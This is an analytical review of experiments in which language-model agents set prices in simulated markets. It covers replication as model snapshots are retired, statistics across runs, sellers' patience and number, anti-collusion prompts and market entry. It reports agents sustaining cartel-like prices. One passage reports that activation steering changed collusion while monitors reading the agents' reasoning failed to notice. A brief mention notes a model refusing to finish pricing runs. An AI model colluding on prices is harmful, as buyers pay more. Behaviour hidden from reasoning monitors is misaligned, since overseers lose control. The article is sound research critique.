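Several other experiments will soon be impossible to repeat exactly. OpenAI will shut down two models on December 11, 2026: GPT-5-nano, which Lee put in markets with three other companies' models, and GPT-5-mini, which produced the main meta-game results. Lee collected data in September, so other researchers had about three months to repeat the study exactly. The remaining GPT-4o snapshots will shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice for these snapshots, although its policy sets six as the usual minimum for generally available models. Fine-tuned versions, including the "rational" and "moral" agents that Lu and colleagues trained, shut down with the model they came from. Researchers won't be able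 to train replacements on OpenAI's self-service platform, which stops accepting new training jobs on January 6. GPT-5.2 is not among the models due to shut down, so the rerun can still be repeated.

Firms face the same deadlines. A shop whose pricing agent ran on gpt-4-0613 had to switch by October, and OpenAI's recommended substitute was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model several generations newer. A deployed pricing agent's behavior can therefore change on a date the model's supplier chooses, even if the firm hasn't changed the prompt. Findings from one snapshot are weak evidence about prices after the switch unless they also hold for the replacement, so tests like the GPT-5.2 rerun are more useful to a regulator than a perfect repetition on GPT-4 would be.

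### Why a run counts only once

The last 50 periods of 21 runs contain 2,100 prices, two for each period, but these are closer to 21 independent pieces of evidence than to 2,100.

Prices within a run depend on earlier prices in that run. Suppose an agent happens to open at 2.20 instead of 1.80, and its rival also starts high. The resulting profit goes into the record, the agent notes that high prices work, and its next few experiments stay near 2.20. By period 102 the opening price has dropped out of the 100-period record, but the notes and later prices it influenced remain. Lee's 20 all-Gemini runs all opened at the same price, but only four stayed there.

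The regression on the GPT-4 data shows how prices can keep differing between runs even though random shocks fade quickly. Under P1, if both sellers' prices rise by the same amount by chance, 59 percent of the rise remains one period later (0.484 + 0.103) and less than 1 percent after ten periods. But the regression gives each seller in each run its own constant, so prices fall back towards that run's level, which may be well above or below the level in other runs. With DeepSeek-V3.1, Garra's P1 coefficients add up to 0.996, so the shocks themselves hardly fade.

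For the statistics, it helps to separate two kinds of spread. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of the levels at which different runs settle, and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of prices around the level within a run. With $R$ runs and $m$ periods from each, and treating the periods as independent apart from their shared level, the variance of the overall average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Rm}.$$

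Longer runs shrink only the second term. Suppose $\sigma_b$ is 0.25, $\sigma_w$ is 0.05, and 21 runs have 50 periods each. The standard error is then 0.055, and it stays there to three decimal places if each run has 500 periods instead. A researcher who treated the original 1,050 period averages as independent would report 0.008, about one-seventh of the correct value.

Fish and colleagues avoid this mistake. Their price tests use only one seller from each run, because the two sellers respond to each other and so are not independent either.

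### How many runs are enough?

The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the average price is

$$\bar p\pm t_{R-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt R},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the run averages and $t_{R-1}$ is a multiplier that grows as the number of runs falls. Fish and colleagues don't report $s$ for the rerun, but the profits allow a rough guess. If both sellers in each run charged the same steady price, a spread of $s$ around 1.79 would lower the average profit by about $58s^2$. The actual profit is 5.3 below the 32.5 that a uniform price of 1.79 would earn, which gives an $s$ of about 0.30. Unequal prices within runs probably cause part of the shortfall, so 0.25 is a reasonable working value.

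| Runs | Multiplier | Half-width | Interval around 1.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.31 | 1.48 to 2.10 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.18 | 1.61 to 1.97 |
| 21 | 2.09 | 0.11 | 1.68 to 1.90 |

With five runs, the interval covers nearly the whole range from the one-shot Nash price to well above the joint-profit price. Ten runs would rule out an average price at the Nash level but not one at the joint-profit level. With 21 runs, the interval excludes both benchmarks, though it only narrowly excludes the joint-profit price. With three runs per condition, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment, the same spread would give a half-width of 0.62, which is more than the distance between the benchmarks.

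Comparing two prompts takes more data because both averages are uncertain. With 21 runs for each prompt and the same spread, the half-width for the difference is 0.16, and the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.22. Lu and colleagues found a gap of 0.31 between P1 and P2 for untrained GPT-4o. If the gap for GPT-5.2 is that large, 21 runs with P2 would very likely have been enough to detect it.

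These intervals assume that the run averages have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and in this literature they often don't. Lee's all-DeepSeek runs, for example, fell into two groups, and their average describes few of them. A list of the run averages takes one line per run and would be more informative than any interval. The intervals also cover only the randomness of repeated runs with one prompt and one model, so a narrow interval does not make it safer to apply the result to another prompt.

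### What a repeatable study records

Since the model may be gone by the time anyone wants to check a result, researchers need to save more than they would for an ordinary computer simulation:

- the exact snapshot, the company that served it, and the date and time of every run
- all settings, including temperature, reasoning effort, the placement of each part of the prompt, and how the memory works
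- the full text of every prompt and reply
- every retry and every abandoned run
- the code, with the demand formula and the rules for extracting a price from the reply
- the result of each run, as well as the averages

When a reply did not fit their template, Fish and colleagues sent the query again up to ten times, and stopped the run if every retry failed. In the monopoly test, they had to retry 0.3 percent of GPT-4's queries but 9 percent of GPT-3.5's, or roughly 27 in a run of 300 periods. If badly formatted replies tend to come with unusual prices, discarding them changes the average price. Leaving out abandoned runs raises the same problem on a larger scale. Claude 2.1 refused to finish most of its monopoly runs, so a firm could hardly have used it, but an average over only the completed runs would hide this.

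Full transcripts let other people reanalyse an experiment after the model has been shut down. They could use a better classifier to search the agents' plans for talk of retaliation, or check whether some prices were typing errors. But they could not find out how the agents would have responded to something that never happened in the runs.

Researchers could also check whether the model stayed the same while they were collecting data. The method that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used would cost about 14 cents a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. It can often detect a single step of further training, but it works only where the provider returns token probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed an alternative that needs only the text:

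1. Send many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those that produce different first tokens. On these prompts, two tokens are almost tied.
2. Send the remaining prompts many more times and record how often each token comes first.
3. Repeat this later. Even a tiny change in the model tends to break the ties, so the proportions shift.

They found such prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tried. With GPT-5.2, both methods require the researcher to turn reasoning off, because OpenAI doesn't otherwise allow users to set the temperature or see token probabilities. This check would probably catch a change to the underlying model, but it might miss one that affects only the "high" reasoning setting used in the experiment. A detected change might not affect prices, so the researcher would need to do a few extra pricing runs to find out.

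### Open weights or the product that firms use?

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The downloaded file stays the same, and no company can withdraw it. Researchers could in principle reproduce an entire run word for word if they used their own hardware, software like that of Thinking Machines Lab, and a saved sequence of random draws.

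Researchers who choose an open-weight model for its stability have to run it themselves, because a company hosting it may change it. Of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected in 2025, 34 affected open-weight models that companies were hosting for customers.

Open models may behave differently from the commercial products firms buy. In Tran and Yu's tests, the open gpt-oss models priced near the Nash level, while GPT-5.2, which nobody can download, sometimes reached cartel-like prices and matched a forced price cut. A competition authority that accepted only fully repeatable experiments would have missed the GPT-5.2 result.

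Running the same code on both an open model and a commercial one costs little more than running it on one. Other researchers could then verify the code and analysis on the open model indefinitely, while the commercial model provides evidence about agents that firms might be using now. If the results differ, the commercial result is more relevant to firms that buy that product, and researchers should repeat that experiment before the provider shuts down the snapshot.

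## Changing the horizon, the data and the number of sellers

Jussi Keppo, Yuze Li, Gerry Tsoukalas and Nuo Yuan also picked an open-weight model so that others could repeat their work. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, they make competing sellers differ in patience, data and algorithm, and vary the number of sellers from two to five. They conclude that collusion between language-model agents is fragile, because real firms differ in most of these respects. Prices did fall when two sellers differed in patience or data, which supports their conclusion. But the paper overstates how much collusion declines as sellers are added, because it compares every market with the two-seller Nash price.

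### How much patience collusion needs

In the standard duopoly, sellers can sustain collusion at the joint-profit price only if each has a discount factor, $\delta$, of at least 0.39. The discount factor is the weight a seller gives next period's profit relative to this period's, so a seller with a factor of 0 ignores the future.

The general rule weighs the one-time gain from undercutting, $G$, against the profit lost in every later period, $L$, once the rival has gone back to the one-shot Nash price for good. Seen from today, those losses add up to

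$$\delta L+\delta^2L+\delta^3L+\dots=\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}L.$$

The seller does better to hold its price if this sum is at least as large as $G$, which rearranges to

$$\delta\ge\frac{G}{G+L}.$$

Keppo and colleagues prove that, when demand is linear, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises with the collusive price. The same pattern holds under logit demand, where a discount factor of 0.26 is enough to sustain a price of 1.80. Every seller has to meet the minimum, so one impatient seller can break up the collusion.

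Their model allows only two prices, the collusive one and the Nash one, so a seller that undercuts must drop to the Nash price. In the logit market, a seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.47 earns 36.8, while the most profitable cut, to 1.66, earns 41.2. If only the larger cut were available, the minimum discount factor that sustains collusion would be 0.21. The restriction therefore makes collusion look easier to sustain than it is, although more patient sellers still sustain it more easily.

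Now suppose the rival notices a price cut only with probability $\rho$, and collusion continues if it doesn't. The expected loss per period shrinks to $\rho L$, and the condition becomes

$$\delta\ge\frac{G}{G+\rho L}.$$

If the rival notices half of all cuts, the threshold at the joint-profit price rises from 0.39 to 0.56. If it notices a tenth of them, the threshold is 0.87. A seller's poor data therefore weakens collusion because its rival can undercut it without much risk. But a seller with a discount factor of 0.95, the value in the experiments, would hold its price even if the rival noticed only 3.4 percent of cuts. In theory, then, poor data should matter to such patient sellers only when they miss almost every cut.

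### Why a known last period matters

If both sellers know that the game ends after period 300, each charges the one-shot Nash price in that period, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. In period 299, both know that the next price will be the same whatever they do, so a price cut would again go unpunished and they charge the Nash price then too. The same reasoning applies to period 298 and so on back to the first period. This argument, called backward induction, rules out collusion however patient the sellers are.

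Some language models, like people, do not follow the argument to its conclusion. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports on 25 models in ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate was 87 percent in the first round, stayed above 54 percent through the ninth, and fell to zero in the tenth. It evidently took the end of the game into account only in the last round. People in comparable experiments still cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round.

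Keppo and colleagues avoid the problem because their agents do not know how long the game will last. The prompt gives the number of the current round but not of the last one, so high prices do not contradict the theory. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had to correct a mistake on this point. Its first version compared the models' cooperation with the prediction for a known last round, although the models had no information about when the game would end.

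An unknown end is also more realistic. A shop may know when it must sell a season's stock, but it will usually face the same competitors next season.

### The experiments

The main agent runs on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a mid-sized model of 32 billion parameters trained to reproduce the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt contains the unit cost, a discount factor, the last 100 rounds and the agent's latest plan. The discount factor is 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for myopic ones. Each condition has 10 runs of up to 1,000 periods.

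A run stops early if, for 100 periods in a row, all sellers' prices are within 5 percent of the lowest one. This rule tests only whether the sellers charge similar prices, though Keppo and colleagues often describe meeting it as reaching sustained collusion. Myopic sellers charging the competitive price meet it easily. Stopping the run at that point also makes it impossible to tell how long high prices would have lasted.

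The researchers first checked that the model could solve a pricing problem when the prompt included the demand formula. In 50 trials of the two-seller game, its answer was within 5 percent of the correct price 46 times for one seller and 42 times for the other. This is a weak test because, with the values they chose (quality 4, cost 3, outside option 1 and $\mu$ = 0.1), the Nash price is 3.12 and the joint-profit price is 3.15. A 5 percent margin covers both, and even a price equal to cost. In a second, more useful check, the model acted as a monopolist that had to learn demand from its sales. It settled at a price of 1.82, about 1 percent above the best price.

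The results for two sellers were:

| Pair | Average price | Above the Nash price | Average periods before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both myopic | 1.472 | 0% | 159 |
| Both patient | 1.801 | 22% | 195 |
| Patient and myopic | 1.619 | 10% | 141 |
| Full data and own data only | 1.576 | 7% | 151 |
| 32B and 14B models | 1.775 | 21% | 458 |
| Language model and frozen Q-learning | 1.506 (lower seller) | 2% | never converged |
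| Language model and adaptive Q-learning | 1.583 (lower seller) | 8% | never converged |

Two patient sellers pricing at 1.80 have a profit index of 0.90, close to perfect collusion. The standard deviations across runs are all below 0.04, so chance cannot explain the main differences. But the results come from one family of models and one prompt.

### A patient seller facing a myopic one

In theory, collusion fails when one of the two sellers is myopic, yet prices stayed 10 percent above the Nash level. Keppo and colleagues treat this as weakened collusion, but it can also be explained without a threat of retaliation.

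In the run described in detail, the patient seller held its price at about 1.65 and the myopic one at about 1.60. Against a rival at 1.65, the best price for the current period is 1.55, but charging 1.60 lowers that period's profit by less than 1 percent, so the myopic seller was roughly following its instructions. The patient seller's price also makes sense. If its rival always gives the best reply to its last price, the patient seller can raise the rival's price by raising its own. By the demand formula, it does best at about 1.64, where it earns 23.7 a period instead of the Nash profit of 22.3. The two prices would then average 1.59, or 8 percent above the Nash level.

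This calculation uses a single run, and the close match may be partly luck. But it suggests that much of the 10 percent could remain even if neither seller punished the other. The paper's model cannot represent this case because it allows only two prices.

The paper suggests that differences in patience between firms, such as startups and large companies, could protect buyers. That goes well beyond the experiment, which used only discount factors of 0 and 0.95. If a period is a day, even the agent with a factor of 0.95 values profit a month away at about a fifth of today's. A startup that wanted a return of 30 percent a year would have a daily factor of 0.9993, so it too would be far more patient than collusion requires. The myopic agent, with a factor of 0, is less like a startup than like an agent whose manager has told it to maximize only today's profit.

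### Hiding the rival's prices

In the data experiment, both sellers were patient. One saw its rival's past prices, and the other saw only its own prices, sales and profits. The average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58.

In the example run, the seller without rival data settled at 1.60. The seller with that data tried a higher price, got no response, and moved to 1.55. The best short-run reply to 1.60 is 1.53, so the better-informed seller ended up pricing much like an ordinary short-run competitor facing a fixed price.

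Keppo and colleagues attribute the lower prices to the uninformed seller's inability to detect a price cut, but in this market it could have detected one from its own sales. Demand has no random component, so if a seller holds its price and sells less, its rival must have cut. If both charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.61, the other's sales fall from 41 units to 28. The agent either failed to draw this inference or had no rival price to guide its search for a higher price. The second seems more likely, since in the example the agent chose 1.60 almost at once and the sellers never reached a collusive price that either could undercut.

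Outside the laboratory, a drop in sales has many possible causes, so hiding prices should make a rival's price cuts harder to detect than it did in the experiment. But shop prices are often public. The paper presents its result as support for the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, over competitors' nonpublic data. A closer test would remove rival data from both sellers, but the study has no such condition.

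### Other algorithms and smaller models

To test a market with different kinds of algorithm, Keppo and colleagues first trained two Q-learning programs against each other. They then paired one of these programs with a patient language model, testing both a frozen version of the program that no longer learned and an adaptive version that kept updating and experimenting.

Neither pairing met the convergence rule. A program that jumps between prices will fail it whether those prices are high or low, so this result shows instability rather than competition. For runs that did not converge, the paper reports the lower seller's price in period 1,000, not the average of both, so the rises of 2 and 8 percent are minimums for the market in that period. The paper rates collusion as "low" with the adaptive program and "medium" with unequal data, although the price rise was slightly larger with the adaptive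 program.

According to the paper, Q-learning programs cannot interpret a language model's attempts to cooperate. That may be true, but an unfamiliar opponent may be enough to cause the breakdown. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, Q-learning programs also stopped colluding at first when paired with other Q-learning programs they had not trained with. Few firms seem to use Q-learning for pricing, so a test against a simple rule, such as "charge one cent less than the cheapest rival", would be more informative about real shops.

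Pairing the 32B model with a 14B model hardly lowered the price, but it more than doubled the time the sellers took to converge, to 458 periods. At one price change a day, that is 15 months, long enough for a firm to have replaced either model.

Keppo and colleagues call the larger model the leader because its price was steadier and the smaller model's price moved towards it. By the end of their example run, though, the leader charged 1.75 and the follower 1.80. At those prices the leader earns 34.3 a period and the follower 30.0. In Lee's markets with models from several vendors, the leader kept its price up and earned less than the others. The cheaper seller earned more in both studies, but it was the leader only in Keppo and colleagues' run.

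### Three, four and five sellers

The published result is that prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. All these figures use 1.47 as the competitive price, which is correct only for two sellers. The Nash price falls to 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31 as sellers enter. The corrected figures are:

| Sellers | Price | Published rise | Corrected rise | Profit index | Patience needed |
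|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 22% | 22% | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.632 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.514 (lowest seller) | 3% | 15% | 0.36 | 0.62 |

(The profit index assumes that all sellers charge the price shown. The last column is the lowest discount factor at which the joint-profit price is sustainable.)

Four sellers raised prices by about the same percentage as two. Five sellers priced clearly above the competitive level, and by more than the table shows, because 1.514 is again the lowest price in the market. Adding sellers beyond three weakened collusion, as the profit index shows, but did not bring prices back to the competitive level. The abstract of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* for Tsoukalas's July 2026 talk still states that increasing the number of language models breaks up collusion, and there is no sign of a correction.

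The last column also bears on why agents might collude less when there are more sellers. In theory, sellers must be more patient to sustain collusion as their number grows, because each has more business to take from the others. But a discount factor of 0.95 is far above the threshold even with five sellers, so undercutting still wouldn't be worthwhile for a patient seller. The paper's explanation, that sellers become less certain what the others will do, better fits any drop in collusion.

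The convergence rule also contributes to the apparent breakdown. It requires all sellers' prices to stay close together for 100 periods, which becomes harder with each additional seller even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose each seller tries an unusual price in one period out of 200. Two sellers would complete a given stretch of 100 periods without interruption 37 percent of the time, and five sellers only 8 percent.

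The perfect score for three sellers may be a coincidence. Their joint-profit price is exactly 2.00, which agents might choose just because it is a round number. Multiplying all costs and prices by 3.2, as Fish and colleagues do in some runs, would move the joint-profit price to 6.40. If the agents then settled at 6.00 or 7.00, that would be stronger evidence of a preference for round numbers than of collusion.

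Some researchers adjust the market's parameters when they add sellers to keep the benchmark prices the same, but this can also fail. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) sets quality to 3 and $\mu$ to 0.315 in its three-seller games to keep both benchmarks close to their two-seller values. The Nash price does stay at 1.47, but with the outside option unchanged, the demand formula gives a joint-profit price of about 2.85 instead of 1.92. Recomputing the benchmarks for each market is safer.

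Keppo and colleagues regard their result as extending findings from experiments with people. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had people choose quantities in markets with two to five sellers. They found some collusion with two sellers, output near the Nash level with three, and no collusion with four or five. On the corrected figures, the language models look less like people than Keppo and colleagues suggest, since collusion was strongest with three sellers and some remained with five.

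The comparison is loose because choosing quantities is a different game from choosing prices. When a rival produces more, a seller's best reply is to produce less, but when a rival cuts its price, the best reply is a smaller price cut. Still, these runs don't support a competition authority using a rule of thumb from human experiments to stop worrying about collusion once a market has four sellers.

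### GPT-5-mini and the price of bad optimization

The researchers repeated some conditions with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in five runs each. They also added an instruction to avoid collusion, without specifying how.

| Pair | Price | Against the Nash price | Implied profit index | Price with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.31 | +57% | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| Patient and myopic | 2.00 | +36% | 0.96 | 1.05 |
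| Full data and own data only | 2.09 | +42% | 0.83 | 1.44 |
| Both myopic | 1.05 | −29% | −1.75 | 1.03 |

Keppo and colleagues read the first four prices as confirmation that differences between sellers weaken collusion. But when two patient sellers both charge 2.31, each earns 23.9, barely more than under competition, and each would earn 41 percent more if both charged 1.92. Pairs that differ in patience charge less and come much closer to the maximum joint profit. So the difference in patience did lower prices for buyers, but it may have done so by correcting the patient sellers' mistake of pricing above the most profitable level, rather than by weakening collusion.

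The myopic pair made the opposite mistake. A seller that cares only about today's profit should charge the price that earns the most given its rival's current price. If the rival charges 1.05, that price is about 1.33 and earns 7.9, while matching the rival earns 2.3. Perhaps the model was applying the textbook result that sellers of identical products compete their prices down to cost. But the products in this market differ a little, and a model that studied its sales record should have noticed the difference.

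The two errors together exaggerate the effect of patience. Prices rose from 1.05 to 2.31 when both sellers became patient, an increase almost three times the gap between the competitive and joint-profit prices. A firm would probably notice that its agent was earning a tenth of what it could, and would either rewrite the prompt or switch the agent off, so averages this extreme are poor forecasts of what deployed pricing agents would charge, even if the direction of the effect is right.

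### Telling agents not to collude

With GPT-5-mini, the instruction not to collude lowered patient sellers' prices from 2.31 to 1.04, just above cost. Buyers would benefit, but each seller would earn about 2.2 a period, a tenth of its competitive profit. Few firms would keep such an instruction unless a court ordered them to. The result also doesn't show that the agents understood where competition ends and collusion begins, since the law doesn't require anyone to sell at cost.

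The effect also depends on the model. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested similar instructions on a smaller relative of the main DeepSeek model, with 7 billion parameters. These agents started near the Nash price and played 300 periods, in 20 runs per prompt:

| Instruction | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
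| Maximize profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |
| Maximize profit, with an explicit prompt to collude | 1.78 | 0.61 |

Agents told to avoid collusion charged more than agents told to collude, but earned less. Judged by profits alone, the warning would have seemed to work, even though buyers paid more. The paper attributes this to the extra text making a small model less rational, and reports that GPT-5.4 responded to such prompts in the intended direction. A firm that adds a line about competition law to its prompt therefore cannot assume that prices will fall. It has to test the line on the model it uses, and again when the model changes.

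Reading the agent's reasoning would not establish whether it had obeyed. The same researchers changed the 7B model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal state as it wrote. The profit index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, depending on the pattern's strength and sign. Yet a model's estimate of the chance of collusion, based on the written reasoning, stayed between 32 and 34 percent, and a panel of seven models could not reliably detect the shift either. This is a reason for caution about the agents' remarks on avoiding price wars quoted by Keppo and colleagues, who call such remarks suggestive and make no claim about the mechanism.

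### Why a number worked where words did not

The discount factor had a large effect in these experiments, whereas P3, the prompt that told GPT-4 to prefer early profit to late profit, had none. Fish and colleagues had reason to expect an effect from P3, since a laboratory experiment they cite, by Feinberg and Husted (1993), found a similar effect in people.

The simplest explanation, under which the two results don't conflict, is that one instruction is stronger than the other. A discount factor of 0 rules out any concern for the future, whereas even a slight preference for the present satisfies P3.

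The response to the horizon also varies by model. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 in a game where players choose whether to help each other at their own expense. Most models cooperated more as the factor rose, especially models built for reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, unlike GPT-4. But even advanced models can respond in opposite ways. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), each round of a prisoner's dilemma had a stated chance of being the last. When that chance rose from 10 to 25 percent, Google's Gemini became less forgiving, as theory predicts, while OpenAI's model became more forgiving.

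Third, the discount factor may work as a cue. The term comes from textbooks that explain how patience sustains collusion, and these were presumably in the models' training data. One DeepSeek agent wrote that its factor of 0.95 "stresses future gains without engaging in a ruinous price war". If the term leads the agent to reproduce a textbook strategy, the effect may not appear when a manager instead writes "we need cash this quarter".

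In all of these pricing experiments, the discount factor is only an instruction. It does not change what the agent earns, so an agent could not learn from the sales record that it was being too patient. Experiments with people usually make the future actually uncertain. Normann and colleagues, for example, gave each pricing game a 95 percent chance of continuing after every period, which has the same effect on a rational player as a discount factor of 0.95. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) also uses a random end, with language models in a prisoner's dilemma, and compares it with a known end.

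Researchers could do the same in the logit duopoly, setting the chance of continuing at 0.3 in some runs and 0.5 in others, on either side of the 0.39 threshold. They could describe this chance in plain words to half the agents and as a discount factor to the rest. If prices changed between 0.3 and 0.5 under both descriptions, the agents would be responding to the incentive. If prices changed only under the discount-factor description, the 22 percent rise for patient sellers would be weak evidence about agents whose prompts come from ordinary managers.

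## Letting a new seller enter

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers between runs, but no seller could join or leave during a run. In real markets, high profits attract newcomers, so a collusive price lasts only if entry is slow, costly or likely to set off a price war. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reports that cartels occasionally break up because members cheat, but that entry and changing economic conditions are bigger challenges. The standard game tests whether collusion survives cheating, but it doesn't allow entry.

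### A third seller at 1.60

Suppose two incumbents charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 each. A third seller with the same quality and cost enters at 1.60, close to its most profitable price of 1.59. In the demand formula, each incumbent has a score of 1.38, the newcomer has 4.95, and the option of buying nothing has 1, totaling 8.71. The newcomer sells 56.9 units at a margin of 0.60 and earns 34.1. Each incumbent's sales drop from 36.7 units to 15.8, and its profit to about 14.5.

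The entry cost needed to keep a new seller out depends on how the incumbents respond. Suppose they take one period to react and the new seller has a discount factor of 0.95. A steady profit in all later periods is then worth 19 times the profit per period.

| After the first period | Newcomer's profit per period | Entry cost that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| The newcomer leaves | 0 | 34 |
| Incumbents charge 1.00, their unit cost | 3.9 | 108 |
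| All three charge the Nash price, 1.37 | 12.0 | 262 |
| All three collude at 2.00 | 25.0 | 509 |
| Incumbents stay at 1.92 | 34.1 | 683 |

An entry cost of 300, about nine periods of an incumbent's profit, would deter a newcomer that expected competition but not one that expected to join the collusion. If a period is a day, a newcomer that wanted a return of 30 percent a year would enter and compete as long as entry cost no more than about 17,000, or 500 days of an incumbent's profit. Prices of 1.92 would therefore be hard to maintain for long in a market like this one unless entry was very expensive or something else kept newcomers out.

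### Hit-and-run entry and sunk costs

The first row of the table describes hit-and-run entry. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, defined a contestable market as one with free entry and costless exit. A newcomer can undercut the incumbents, collect its profit and leave before they change their prices. Any above-normal profit then attracts entrants, and with two or more sellers the price has to equal marginal cost. Baumol offered this as a benchmark and said that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable.

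Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, showed that even a tiny sunk cost can overturn the result. An airline that leaves a route can resell its planes but cannot recover what it spent on advertising, which is a sunk cost. If products are identical and entry would drive prices down to cost, a newcomer could never earn back even a tiny sunk cost, so it stays out and the incumbent can charge the monopoly price. In the logit market, the products differ a little, so each of three competing sellers still earns 12.0 a period and a tiny sunk cost would not deter entry.

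Pricing software affects how long a newcomer can profit before incumbents react. An agent that changes its price every hour leaves little time for hit-and-run entry, but Lee's Gemini sellers seldom reacted to undercutting once prices had settled. A newcomer facing such sellers might keep earning 34 for a while.

The threat of entry can also lower prices. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes Goolsbee and Syverson's finding that airlines cut fares when Southwest Airlines became more likely to enter, before it had done so. One explanation is limit pricing, in which an incumbent charges less to convince a potential entrant that the incumbent's costs are low, so that the entrant stays out. The standard game has no potential entrants, so its agents have no such reason to cut prices.

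### Fight the newcomer or let it in?

Incumbents can make entry unprofitable by starting a price war. *Entry and Predation*, a study of British shipping cartels between 1879 and 1929, found that the cartels fought the weaker entrants, those with less money, experience or size.

Incumbents can also bring the newcomer into the collusion. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* gives two conditions for incumbents to prefer competing from the start: competition must delay entry, and each of two competing sellers must earn more than each of three colluding sellers. The second condition fails in the standard market, where two competing sellers earn 22.3 each and three colluding sellers earn 25 each. *Sustainable Collusion in Oligopoly with Free Entry* (Friedman and Thisse, 1994) showed that collusion can remain profitable even if the colluders can't prevent entry. In its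 model, the number of firms grows no larger than one-shot competition could support. If every seller in the logit market also had running costs of 10 a period, the limit would be three sellers, because a fourth would reduce competitive profits to 8.15 each, too little to cover those costs.

Entry also weakens the threat of retaliation, because a seller has less to lose by cutting its price now if a newcomer is going to eliminate the collusive profit anyway. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien, Rey and colleagues, 2003) models this with a firm that has some probability of entering in each period, stays for one period and prices at cost. When this model is applied to the logit market, the chance of entry raises the patience needed for collusion in roughly the same way as the chance that a rival misses a price cut. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 would still collude unless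 entry occurred in more than 96 percent of periods. So for patient sellers, losing customers to a newcomer matters far more than the weaker threat of retaliation.

### Garra's three interventions

Garra's experiment, from September 2026, comes closest to letting a new seller enter a market of language models. It compares ways a regulator might bring prices down. GPT-4 was too expensive, so Garra looked for a cheaper model. DeepSeek-V3 failed a test in which it set prices as the only seller, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was usable, and the whole project cost about $100.

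With this model, P1 led to higher prices and total profits than P2 across 21 runs with each prompt. Gaps at least this large would be very unlikely if the prompt made no difference (p = 0.00006 for prices and p = 0.00005 for total profits).

Garra compared the interventions' seven runs per prompt with the seven untreated runs per prompt that used the same currency scale. One intervention added to the prompt a warning that the market "is monitored by an antitrust regulator" and that sustained high prices may lead to penalties. Another deducted expected damages from each seller's profit, and the last added a third seller that priced at random. The table gives average prices over the last 50 periods, with the price index in brackets.

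| Condition | P1 price | P2 price | Runs above Nash, P1 and P2 | p-value for the price gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1.730 (0.57) | 1.398 (−0.17) | 7 and 2 of 7 | 0.01 |
| Warning | 1.582 (0.24) | 1.453 (−0.04) | 6 and 4 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 (0.08) | 1.432 (−0.09) | 3 and 2 of 7 | 0.48 |
| Random entrant | 1.325 (−0.37) | 1.290 (−0.57) | 0 and 0 of 7 | 0.09 |

Garra concludes that the warning and the damages weakened the effect of the prompt, because the gap between P1 and P2 was no longer significant. With seven runs per prompt, that is weak evidence. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.105 for the gap in each of the three conditions without an entrant. The warning reduced the gap from 0.33 to 0.13, but this change of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.15 and could easily be chance. Prices under P2 rose slightly with the warning.

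### How the damages worked

The damages follow a model of cartel enforcement by the economist Joseph Harrington. The regulator keeps a running total $X_t$ of each seller's overcharges, in which old harm fades by 10 percent a period:

$$X_t=0.9\,X_{t-1}+0.15\,\max(0,\,p_t-1.473)\,q_t.$$

It then subtracts $\phi_tX_t$ from the seller's profit, where $\phi_t$ is the probability of detection. This probability starts at 2 percent once 25 periods have passed. It increases when the average price index over the last 25 periods exceeds 0.2. It also increases whenever prices have just gone up. The agents see their reduced profits but not the formula.

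If both sellers hold their price at 1.92, the deduction settles at about 16.3 per period and leaves each with 17.4, less than the competitive profit of 22.3. But moderate collusion is still more profitable than competing. At 1.65 the deduction is only about 2, and each seller keeps 26.9. The P1 sellers ended up well below that price, at 1.51, so the damages alone don't explain why they priced so close to the Nash level. Perhaps a deduction that changed with past prices made it harder for the agents to learn which prices were profitable. A real authority would have to know the Nash price to use this formula.

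### What the random entrant represents

The random entrant draws a new price each period, uniformly at random between 1.43 and 1.52. It doesn't choose whether to enter, try to make a profit or learn, and it cannot leave. The nearest real counterpart might be a shop that adds a fixed markup to a fluctuating wholesale price and ignores its rivals.

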